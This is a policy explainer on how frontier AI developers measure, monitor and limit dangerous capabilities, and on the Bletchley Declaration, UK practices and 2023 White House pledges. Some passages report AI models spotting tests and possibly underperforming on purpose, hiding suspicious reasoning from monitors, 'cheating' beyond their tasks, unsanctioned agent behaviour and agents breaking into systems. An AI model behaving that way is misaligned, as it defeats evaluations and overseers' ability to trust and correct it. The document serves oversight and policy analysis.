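# What developers of the most capable AI models must do to measure, monitor and limit dangerous capabilities

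## Dangerous capabilities and how developers test for them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A handful of companies build such models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Since 2023, governments have asked these developers to measure whether their models could cause severe harm, to monitor what the models do in use, and to limit them where the danger is too great. Parts of that request have become law, but much of it still depends on the companies' promises and their own policies.

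Developers have to measure dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause severe harm through misuse or accident. Governments and developers mostly worry about four areas. A model might help someone with no training make a chemical or biological weapon. It might find and exploit flaws in computer networks, with or without a human hacker directing it. It might escape human control, for instance by copying itself to computers that its developer does not run. And it might do AI research well enough to speed up the development of its successors, which harms nobody directly but leaves less time to notice and deal with the other dangers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found that most company policies concentrate on weapons, cyberattack and autonomous behaviour. Several companies added sections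 on manipulation in 2025.

### Why laws count computing power

Laws that impose duties on frontier models have to define which models they cover. Capability is a poor legal test because nobody knows what a model can do until it exists, and two competent testers can get different scores from the same model. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, is easier to determine, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. A common estimate is six times the number of adjustable parameters in the model times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold in the EU's AI Act (10²⁵) and below the one in California's frontier AI law (10²⁶).

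Training compute works as a proxy for capability because more of it has generally meant a more capable model. The proxy is getting weaker because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, developers can now also improve results by letting a model compute for longer while it answers, which doesn't count towards the training total. Counting training FLOP is still a reasonable way to decide which developers should have to answer questions, but only testing can determine whether a particular model is dangerous.

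### Measuring

The cheapest capability evaluation is a benchmark. A developer asks the model expert-written questions, such as how to rescue a failing cell culture, and compares its score with that of human specialists. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests frontier models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. While models scored below experts, their scores were decent evidence of low risk. Once models outscored experts, the benchmark no longer provided that evidence, and it was unclear how much a high-scoring model would help someone doing laboratory work.

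Task runs come closer to real use. The developer gives the model tools and a job, such as breaking into a mock company network, and counts how often it succeeds. The model works inside a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the outside world. In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and adapt to the model's responses, so they find problems that fixed tests don't cover. But their results are hard to reproduce. Bengio and colleagues note that the make-up of the team, the number of attack rounds and the available tools can all change the outcome significantly. Human trials are the slowest but most direct method. Researchers give some people the model and others only the internet, set both groups the same work, and measure the difference in their results, which is called the model's "uplift".

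Any of these methods can prove that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. A model that manages a task once in twenty tries has about a 60% chance of failing all of a tester's first ten tries. Plain prompts, missing tools and refusals to answer also hide abilities, and a determined misuser may have months to get past them. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a catalogue of possible safety practices, therefore included giving outside evaluators enough time, versions of the model without its safety measures, and the means to train it further. Developers have an incentive to skip this work, because weaker testing produces lower capability scores, which make release easier.

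### Monitoring and limiting

Tests cover only the tasks and times a developer chooses, so developers also have to monitor odd results during training, what the model does when their own staff use it, and what the public asks of it. In an update to the same report a few months earlier, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) listed what developers can monitor: the hardware, the requests coming in, the model's internal computations, the reasoning text that some models write before they answer, and the answers themselves. Reading the reasoning text is useful, but if a developer uses what it finds there to train the model, the model may learn to leave suspicious steps out of the text and continue the behaviour.

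To lower the risk from a dangerous capability, developers start with safeguards. They can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse, filter requests and answers, and restrict sensitive uses to people whose identity they have checked. They can also protect the weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, because anyone who steals them can remove the refusals. If safeguards are not enough, developers can delay the model's release or decide not to release it. No single safeguard is reliable. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2025 that attackers who hid instructions in a model's input still got through about half the time when they had ten attempts. Developers therefore combine several safeguards and hope that one will stop an attack that another misses.

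Which of these duties can apply depends on where a model is in its life.

| Stage | Measuring | Monitoring | Limiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Test smaller or earlier models and extrapolate | Track planned compute and data | Filter training data; secure the computers; do not start |
| Training | Test at checkpoints fixed in advance | Watch for unexpected abilities or behaviour | Pause the run; tighten security |
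| Internal use | Test before staff get access | Log and review what the model does on company systems | Restrict staff access; sandbox the model |
| Release | Run full tests; bring in outside evaluators | Put misuse detection in place | Add refusals and filters; release in steps; delay or withhold |
| Use after release | Test again at intervals and after updates | Look for misuse; report incidents | Close accounts; strengthen filters; withdraw access |

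Outsiders see less of internal use than of any other stage. The leading companies have in-house systems that are more capable than anything they sell, and a model can do damage there, or be stolen, before anyone has published anything about it. In 2023 the UK government suggested that some models might need tighter security before even the developer's own staff used them. Once a developer openly releases a model by publishing its weights for download, the "limiting" entry in the table's last row is no longer an option, because nobody can recall the copies. Users can also undo much of the protection. Attempts to make a model unlearn harmful knowledge, for example, can fail after further training on fewer than 100 examples, according to Bengio and colleagues in the 2025 update.

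### From a test result to a decision

Most developers' policies contain an if-then rule: if a model reaches a certain level of capability, the developer will apply certain safeguards or stop. This level is called a capability threshold, and developers set it in advance so that they don't make the decision under pressure to launch.

A developer decides not to release a model that can give a novice serious help with a known biological weapon unless stronger safeguards are in place. Nobody can test for this ability directly, so the developer uses a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions on which working virologists average 50%, and treats a score of 50% as the sign that the threshold is close. It sets an alert level at 40% because its testers may have missed some of what the model can do, and because better tools may raise the score after the test. The UK government described such "buffer"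 thresholds as a way to avoid overshooting the real threshold.

The model scores 37% with plain prompts and 44% once testers give it a search tool and several tries at each question. The developer goes by the higher figure. It cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold, and its own rule requires extra safeguards in that case, even without proof. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all in roughly this position in 2025, when they put extra safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models could help with biological weapons.

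The developer then adds a filter for dangerous biology and attacks it to see how well it works. The filter's protection depends heavily on account monitoring. If it blocks 98% of harmful requests, someone who can try fifty times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the tries are independent. Closing the account at the third blocked request cuts that chance to about 6%. The attacker could then open another account, so the developer also checks identities.

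Someone at the company must then judge whether the remaining danger, called the residual risk, is acceptable. The developer can release the model, release it to vetted customers only, add more safeguards and test again, or hold it back. This judgement is the least rigorous step in the procedure. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking such judgements before release, and company policies typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power. The developer then normally describes its test results and safeguards in a model report, also known as a system card or model card.

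### What 153 novices could and could not show

That example depends on the link between a score on questions and harm in the world. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the link in a real laboratory. The study recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The companies' safety classifiers were off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on tasks that together model the building of a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were, in sequence, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that carried a gene for a fluorescent protein. Participants had no protocol and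 had to work out for themselves which materials to ask for.

Four of the 77 people with AI models finished the core sequence (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). Two more successes in the first group would have reversed the order, so the difference is very weak evidence either way. After the fact, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplies success on a typical task of this sort by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The data are consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling, though a modest benefit is most likely. People with models also reached later steps more often, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

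The result surprised the 77 forecasters and specialists whom Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked to predict it, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median guess was that 27% of the group with models would finish. The virologists guessed 40%. The benefit looks much larger on biology tasks done at a computer, where Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found novices with models 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them. A developer reading the laboratory trial could fairly conclude that benchmarks had overstated how much mid-2025 models helped beginners with laboratory work, and that an average uplift much above 2.6 times was unlikely for those models and users.

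The developer could not conclude that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and with so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. The developer also could not treat the figure as a worst case. Four in ten participants with models never uploaded an image, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat the novices using them. This is another case of the weak-attempt problem, here because of how participants used the models. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it did not cover trained biologists, who may know much better what to ask. The newest model in the trial dates from August 2025, so a developer citing it a year later for a stronger model would be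 using evidence about a different product.

Repeating the trial for each release is not practical. It cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and METR, whose staff helped run it, counted four new frontier models launched while it was under way. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year as a check on the quicker tests, and building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. This seems right for models that a developer can still restrict after release, but it does not help once people have downloaded a model's weights.

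### When the model recognises the test

A further problem, which also affects the quick tests, is that models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models a mix of records from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The score was how often a model would rank a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and among each company's closed models, the newest did best.

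A model that recognises a capability test might underperform on purpose and look safer than it is, or exploit the test's weaknesses and look more capable than it is. In a test of behaviour, it might act well because it expects to be examined, or badly because it has worked out that nothing in the simulation is real. It is unclear how often any of this happens, because Li and colleagues measured whether models can tell tests from real use when asked, and left open whether they act on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites a case where an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Developers therefore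 have less reason to trust a reassuring result and need to rely more on monitoring models in real use.

### Where a duty comes from

"Developers must test their models" can mean four quite different things, depending on who said it.

A declaration by states records what governments agree on. It can set the terms of later rules, but it doesn't bind companies, which have not signed it. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company, with no legal penalty for breaking it. Companies have kept these promises unevenly. In the research that Bengio and colleagues reviewed in 2025, companies were most diligent about marking AI-generated content and least diligent about securing model weights, although securing weights matters more for the dangers described here.

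Company policies are usually far more detailed. In a safety framework, a developer publishes how it tests for severe risks, which thresholds it uses and what it will do when a model reaches one. At least twelve companies had published such a framework by the end of 2025. A company can amend its framework, including when a threshold becomes inconvenient. Independent audits of whether developers follow their own frameworks would help, but Bengio and colleagues found no standardised ones.

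A statute is the only one of the four that a developer cannot withdraw from, but much still depends on who writes the requirements. Legislators can require a particular test or an incident report, which notifies an authority that a model caused or nearly caused serious harm or escaped its limits. They can also require a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that breaks its framework can then face a fine, although it chose the thresholds itself.

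## The Bletchley Declaration of 2023

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union jointly asked developers to be open about how they would measure, monitor and limit dangerous capabilities. The UK government published the agreed text as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The G7 group of large democracies had already published a code of conduct for developers, but far more countries took part in the declaration. They agreed to it on the first day of a two-day summit at Bletchley Park, to which Britain had invited about 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society.

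The countries were Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. New Zealand joined in October 2024. No company signed, although executives of the leading developers came to Bletchley and took part in a session on testing the next day.

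### Two sentences about developers

Only one paragraph of the Declaration covers what developers should do. The states used a stronger verb in the first of its two sentences than in the second.

The Bletchley Declaration affirms that actors developing frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for ensuring that their systems are safe, through safety testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". This does not create a legal responsibility, but it makes it harder for a developer to blame a customer who misused its model or a government that failed to test it. Taken at face value, "ensuring" is also a demanding standard, because a developer that runs every test, finds a serious danger and releases the model anyway has not ensured that the model is safe.

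The word "actors" is broader than "companies", so a state laboratory or university that trained a frontier model would have the same responsibility. The declaration is less clear about which models count. The states defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed "today's most advanced models", plus some specialised systems that could cause harm. Many fairly ordinary models now qualify if "today" means November 2023, but only a handful do if it moves with time. The states gave no figure for computing power that would determine which models qualify.

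The first sentence also contains the paragraph's only "must", which is that safety "must be considered across the AI lifecycle". A requirement to consider safety is weak, but this one applies throughout a model's life, including training, use by the developer's own staff and use after release. A developer that tests a model only once, just before launch, has therefore not done what the states describe. The states did not specify what a developer should do at each stage.

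In the second sentence, the states only "encourage" everyone involved to provide "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about their plans to "measure, monitor and mitigate" capabilities that could do harm. A developer can largely decide for itself what is appropriate to its context. That discretion is sensible for details that would help an attacker, but a developer could also use it to withhold results that would merely embarrass it. Because the states asked for transparency about plans, a developer that publishes a good plan but keeps its test results private has done most of what they encouraged.

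The Declaration has no capability threshold at which a developer must stop, no deadline, no body to check what developers do and no penalty. The states took on somewhat more themselves, resolving to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop policies that could differ from country to country, and meet again in 2024. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), they also backed a scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the *International AI Safety Report*.

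### The practices Britain published beside it

The practical content is in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which the UK government had published five days earlier, on 27 October. It groups 42 practices into nine processes, six of them from areas where leading companies had made pledges in July 2023.

| Process | What a developer would do |
|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | Set thresholds and matching safeguards in advance; prepare to pause |
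| Model evaluations and red teaming | Test before, during and after training; let outsiders test before release |
| Model reporting and information sharing | Brief governments before training, during it and at release; report incidents and near misses |
| Security controls | Protect model weights; vet staff and suppliers |
| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | Give outsiders a way to report flaws |
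| Identifiers of AI-generated material | Develop watermarks and similar marks |
| Research on risks | Study harms and build defences against them |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Filter requests; restrict suspicious accounts; be able to withdraw a model quickly |
| Data input controls and audits | Search training data for dangerous material; let outsiders inspect it |

Responsible capability scaling connects the other eight and consists of seven practices. The first is risk assessment. A developer should assess a model's risks before training it as well as before releasing it, since someone could steal an unreleased model. The assessment should cover unlikely but severe harms. The developer should consider another assessment whenever a change could make the model more dangerous, such as access to new tools.

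The second practice is to set risk thresholds in advance. The developer starts from an outcome it wants to avoid, such as a significant increase in cyberattacks, and translates it into observations specific enough that different people with the same information would agree on whether the model had reached the threshold. Since tests can miss risks, developers should also consider unexpected behaviour and expert forecasts. The government suggested adding buffer thresholds, like the 40% alert level in the biology example. It also suggested consulting governments and other outsiders on the thresholds, because the harm would fall mostly on people outside the company.

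Third, the developer commits to specific safeguards for each threshold and reassesses the remaining risk once they are in place. It tells the relevant government authority when a model reaches a threshold and describes the safeguards it proposes, then reports again before release on the safeguards and the remaining risk. Officials would therefore hear about a dangerous model in time to object, although the government gave nobody the power to block its release.

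The fourth practice is to fit safeguards to the stage a model has reached and to move from small, reversible uses to large or irreversible ones. A developer might let some staff use a model before selling access to the public, and consider publishing the weights only after that. The fifth is to prepare to pause. If a model reaches a threshold before the promised safeguards are ready, the developer should be able to stop the training run or cut back access, which is much harder without preparation. Withdrawing a model that customers rely on is expensive, so the government suggested warning customers in advance that they could lose access.

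The last two practices cover disclosure and accountability. Developers would share details of their assessments with governments and other AI companies, including which tests they run and which teams are responsible. They would also make particular people in the company accountable, for example by having the board approve the policy, and give outsiders a way to verify that the company follows it.

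The government described in some detail what a serious policy would contain, but left every choice to the developer. It called the document a "potential menu" for a very small number of organisations, wrote that it was not mandating any combination of practices, and warned that some might prove infeasible or undesirable.

### What the companies published and how it scored

On the same day, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published their safety policies. Michelle Donelan, Britain's Technology Secretary, had asked them to do so the month before, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Inflection published its policy later.

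The policies were uneven on capability scaling, the most important point. Anthropic had already published a policy on it, OpenAI was still writing one, Microsoft referred readers to OpenAI's unfinished policy, and Google DeepMind was preparing its own.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored the six policies within days, in a review for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. Fifteen researchers compared each policy with the government's 42 practices. They gave two points if a policy met a practice, one if it might have and none if it didn't, for a maximum of 84. At least two people checked each score.

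| Company | Score | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Training data: it answered only about users' data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Capability scaling: policy still in preparation |
| Microsoft | 75% | Capability scaling: relied on OpenAI's policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | Capability scaling: policy not yet public |
| Amazon | 58% | Reporting: no model cards, no commitment to outside audits |
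| Meta | 48% | Security of model weights; monitoring of misuse |

None of the six met the practice of preparing for worst-case misuse, which includes being ready to withdraw a model quickly, and none invited outsiders to examine its training data. All six met the practice of conducting safety research, which the reviewers took as a sign that the government had worded that practice too vaguely.

The ranking is more informative than the percentages. Every practice counted equally, so the seven practices on capability scaling made up a sixth of the score. A company that said nothing about thresholds or pausing could still have scored 83%, one percentage point more than the top-ranked company. Meta's score also partly reflects its choice to publish model weights, since much of the government's advice on misuse only works for a developer that keeps control of its model. The reviewers called the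 government's list "best practice", but the government had said that best practices for frontier AI did not exist yet.

MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), by Nate Soares and Matthew Gray, ranked the policies in a similar order, with Anthropic and OpenAI at the top and Meta at the bottom. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants an indefinite halt to progress towards AI that is smarter than humans, and Soares thought all of the policies deserved an F. Gray found little to compare. One company would pay up to $15,000 to people who reported flaws and another up to $20,000, and he could not tell whether the difference mattered. He thought that judging the companies properly would require looking at their track records.

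### The session on safety testing

On the summit's second day, a smaller group of participants reached a more specific agreement. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. China, which had agreed to the Declaration the day before, is not on the list.

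The participants divided the work between developers and governments. Developers would devise and run safety tests and fix the problems they found. Governments would ensure that someone outside the company also evaluated frontier models before and after release, with particular attention to national security and public safety. Governments also planned to share the results, when they could do so safely, with countries where a model would be used.

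The British documents differ on how firmly participants committed to testing. In the session statement, participants "recognised the importance" of working together on testing. In the chair's summary, the UK government wrote that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release, and that the companies would support independent evaluation of their next models. Neither document specifies how long evaluators would have, which version of a model they would get, or what would happen if they found something alarming.

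The statement also gave each government responsibility for the models "developed within their countries". Most of the companies present were American, so even if Britain built the best testing institute in the world, it would still be evaluating mostly other countries' models, with whatever access their developers chose to give.

According to the chair's summary, several participants thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need to be backed by law. Others suggested that developers should have to prove that models above certain capability levels are safe before releasing them, or that governments should start testing early in training. The participants left these ideas for later summits.

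### A broad consensus or self-policing

In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), who had co-written the scoring of the company policies, called the Declaration an important step because countries as different as Kenya, the United States and China had agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. He was also pleased that they had asked developers to be open about their plans. But the published policies still lacked key details, and he thought outsiders, including governments, needed to oversee them. The Declaration's success would depend on whether countries went on to cooperate on concrete measures.

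The less generous reading is that states had asked developers to police themselves. Just before the summit, Soares argued that what companies write down for governments matters much less than what they do, and that every company will say it is being careful. He was discussing the company policies, but the argument applies equally to the Declaration's sentence about transparency. He wanted panels of independent actuaries, the people who estimate risks for insurers, to assess how dangerous each developer's activities were, so that nobody had to take the developer's word for it. He also asked what the plan was if tests revealed a danger and a developer stopped while smaller groups were close behind, a question the Declaration does not address.

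The second reading is clearly the better description of what developers owed on 2 November 2023, since they owed only what they had chosen to promise. The case for the Declaration rests on what it led to, and there is some evidence in its favour. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety policies of the kind that only Anthropic had ready for Bletchley, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). It's hard to know how many would have done so anyway, since the companies were already under pressure to explain themselves, but the summits gave them an occasion and a date.

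### A tester without a right of access

Britain's main contribution was the AI Safety Institute, a government research body that it launched at the summit and later renamed the AI Security Institute. The Institute's first task was to have an evaluation process ready for the models due in 2024. It gets models by agreement with their developers. At Bletchley, companies said they would let it test models before release, but Britain has passed no law requiring this.

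This arrangement held for Anthropic's models until September 2026. In the spring, Anthropic had given the Institute access to an earlier version of Mythos, its most capable line of models. On 1 September it released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved partners without first giving the Institute access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the *Financial Times*, describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the Institute out of its testing before release. Similar American organisations did get access. Anthropic gave no public explanation at the time, and British officials worried that American companies were becoming protectionist. The week before Anthropic's release, OpenAI had let the Institute test its GPT-6 Astra.

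The problem spread later that month, as Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the Institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. At least part of the reason was that the Trump administration had blocked access for testers outside the United States. This was public by 12 October, when the AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced that testing had resumed, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon among the models, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports. The British government credited the resumption to work with developers and the American government, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

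The interruption lasted only weeks, but it showed that the Institute needs the consent of both the developer and the developer's home government to test a model. This dependence on consent has been a weakness since 2023, because a developer can withhold the model that most needs an independent test. Britain's 2026 Budget provided another £500 million for purposes that include testing frontier AI, but a larger staff would not give the Institute access to a withheld model.

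When the Institute gets access to a model, it makes some of what it learns public. It has published research on what it calls cheating, where a model acts outside its task or breaks rules it was given. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) summarises the finding that cheating could become harder to detect and more damaging as models improve, particularly in cybersecurity. The Institute also reported on unsanctioned behaviour by agents running on Mythos 5. Such findings can help a developer that wants to fix its model and a government assessing the risk, but they do not oblige the developer to change anything or delay a release.

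### No frontier AI bill

Some participants at Bletchley wanted to put voluntary commitments into law, but Britain has not done so. Keir Starmer's Labour government promised AI legislation, but none had appeared by September 2026, when Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reviewed the position under his successor, Andy Burnham. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill that month.

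Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can displace or circumvent human authorities. The bill would also require the government to monitor and restrict the "precursors" of such systems. This is much more drastic than anything in the Declaration, but it has the same measurement problem, because someone would have to establish that a system had this ability before it was too late to ban it. The bill's second reading was due on 13 November 2026, but it had no government backing, and bills from individual MPs rarely become law.

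Ministers preferred to work through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which they had written for other purposes. It covers essential services such as health, energy and water, along with data centres and IT providers, and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In October, after AI agents had broken into outside systems in several incidents, Narayan said the government would look at amending the bill to cover serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, criticised the plans in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* for containing "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". The duty to report might also fall only on victims. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital would have to tell the authorities, but the model's developer might not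 have to.

By the end of November the government's tone had changed more than its legal plans. Burnham told a parliamentary committee on the 30th that AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves with little or no human help. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four "guardrails" that he wants countries to agree on. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be confident that AI is used for good. Burnham hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Incident reports and independent checks would improve significantly on the Declaration's wording. But for now he has asked the companies to be transparent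 and offered them the Institute's help with evaluation, which is roughly what Britain did in 2023. The only bill he promised to pass was the cybersecurity bill.

Four days later, on 4 December, several developers themselves signed a British text, the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting that King Charles III had hosted at a Scottish country house in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity concerned with relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the ten principles, and the signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. They agreed that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that humans must stay in control of it. The principles also mention "potential existential risks", as the Associated Press reported in *King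 Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, and cover the environment, dignified work and access to education.

Unlike the Bletchley Declaration, the principles carry companies' signatures. But they are even less specific about testing, and LaCasse found it unclear whether they bind anyone. It would be difficult to show that a company had broken a promise to make AI honest by design. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, made a more practical suggestion, which UA.News' *Giganci technologiczni uzgodnili 10 zasad rozwoju AI* relays from the BBC. He wants named people to be responsible at every stage of an AI system's life, from design through testing to monitoring. The UK government's suggestions in October 2023 included a similar measure, naming the individuals accountable for key decisions.

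## The 2023 pledges to the White House and the G7 code of conduct

Britain's list of practices drew on eight voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to them in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes these as the first major commitments that leading AI companies made to a government, and scores how well the companies kept them.

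### What the companies promised

Four of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) bear directly on dangerous capabilities.

The first pledge is to red-team new models. For every major public release, companies would have their own staff and outside experts attack the model. They would give significant attention to five areas: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; what a model can do when it has tools or controls physical systems; whether it can copy itself; and societal risks such as bias.

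Companies also agreed to "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They would set up or join a forum for this purpose.

The security commitment covers the weights of unreleased models. A company would limit access to staff who need it for their jobs, keep the weights in a secure environment, and run a programme to detect insiders who might steal or leak them. This is the only one of the four commitments that clearly applies while a model is still in-house.

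Finally, companies would publish a report with every significant new model, including its limitations, the safety evaluations they ran and the results of adversarial testing. They could leave out findings on dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to publish.

The other four commitments are to reward outsiders who report flaws, to mark AI-generated sound and images, to research societal risks, and to use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

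The White House wrote in its introduction that companies have a duty to make sure their products are safe before release. But none of the eight commitments specifies what a company must do if a test finds a dangerous capability. A developer could find that its model gives serious help with a biological weapon, report this responsibly, release the model anyway, and still meet the red-teaming and reporting commitments. The companies also did not specifically promise to monitor for misuse by their customers, although rewards for reporting flaws would uncover some problems after release.

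### Which models counted

The July commitments that mention particular models apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as examples of that frontier, along with DALL-E 2 for images. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out that this excluded any model only as capable as GPT-4 (CNAS 2023). The model-specific commitments therefore covered none of the models the companies were selling when they signed.

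The word "current" is as ambiguous as "today's" in the Bletchley Declaration. If it refers to a frontier that moves with time, a company that takes six months to match its rival's most dangerous model has no obligations under the pledge.

For the September signatories, the White House changed the wording to cover any new model more powerful than the company's own previous best. This was a clear improvement, because Cohere or Stability AI might never have built the industry's most powerful model, and the July wording could have left them with almost no duties.

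But the new wording also has a gap, because it covers only models more powerful than the company's best. If a company has a stronger model in-house, the clause doesn't cover the weaker one it sells to the public. Neither version gives a way to measure "overall more powerful", such as a benchmark or an amount of training compute.

### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own wording. They looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had met each indicator by the end of 2024, which required 480 decisions. They counted only what the companies had published. Two of the researchers made all 480 decisions separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

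One of the three red-teaming indicators is whether a company's red-teaming covered all five areas above. Google's technical report on its Gemini models described red-teaming on weapons and societal risks, among others, but not on the effects of tool use, so Google scored 0 on this indicator. It scored 1 on each of the other two, internal and external red-teaming, which gave it 67% for the commitment. Across all commitments it scored 23 out of 30, or 77%. With this point, it would have tied with Anthropic at 80%.

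Anthropic and OpenAI both got the point. Anthropic got it for describing red-teaming on national security, weapons, and trust and safety. The recorded reason doesn't mention tool use either, so the record doesn't make clear why Anthropic passed and Google failed. Small differences between companies' scores in this study are therefore not very informative.

Large differences in score are more informative than small ones. The companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed less than six months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI safety. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

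| Commitment | Average score | Companies with full marks | Companies at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 35% | 2 | 6 |
| Information sharing | 53% | 2 | 0 |
| Security of model weights | 17% | 0 | 11 |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | 3 | 8 |
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | 14 | 1 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 1 | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 1 | 0 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 0 | 5 |

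Wang and colleagues also give 23% as the average for weight security. The difference is due to Palantir, which gets full marks in their detailed scores but is among the eleven companies they list at zero.

The averages overstate what companies did in two areas. Companies that make no sound or image models, including Anthropic, got all 4 points for marking such content, out of 30 points overall. For information sharing, all 16 companies got a point for belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, the American government's testing body at the time. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had signed agreements that gave the Institute access to their models.

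### What a zero means

The study's main limit is that a company scores zero for anything it does but does not disclose. Companies promised to publish what they were doing under only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting. A company might protect its weights extremely well and not say so, partly because details could help a thief. So the 17% is good evidence that companies disclosed little about weight security, but much weaker evidence that their security was bad.

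Wang and colleagues accept this but note that at least one company met each security indicator with public evidence. Other companies could presumably have said more without helping an attacker. It seems fair to expect a company to state whether it has an insider-threat programme, even if it doesn't explain how the programme works.

A score could also be too high, because a company gets a point for describing a practice and nobody checked whether the description was true. Even accurate scores wouldn't show whether the pledges changed anything, since the companies might have done the same work without them.

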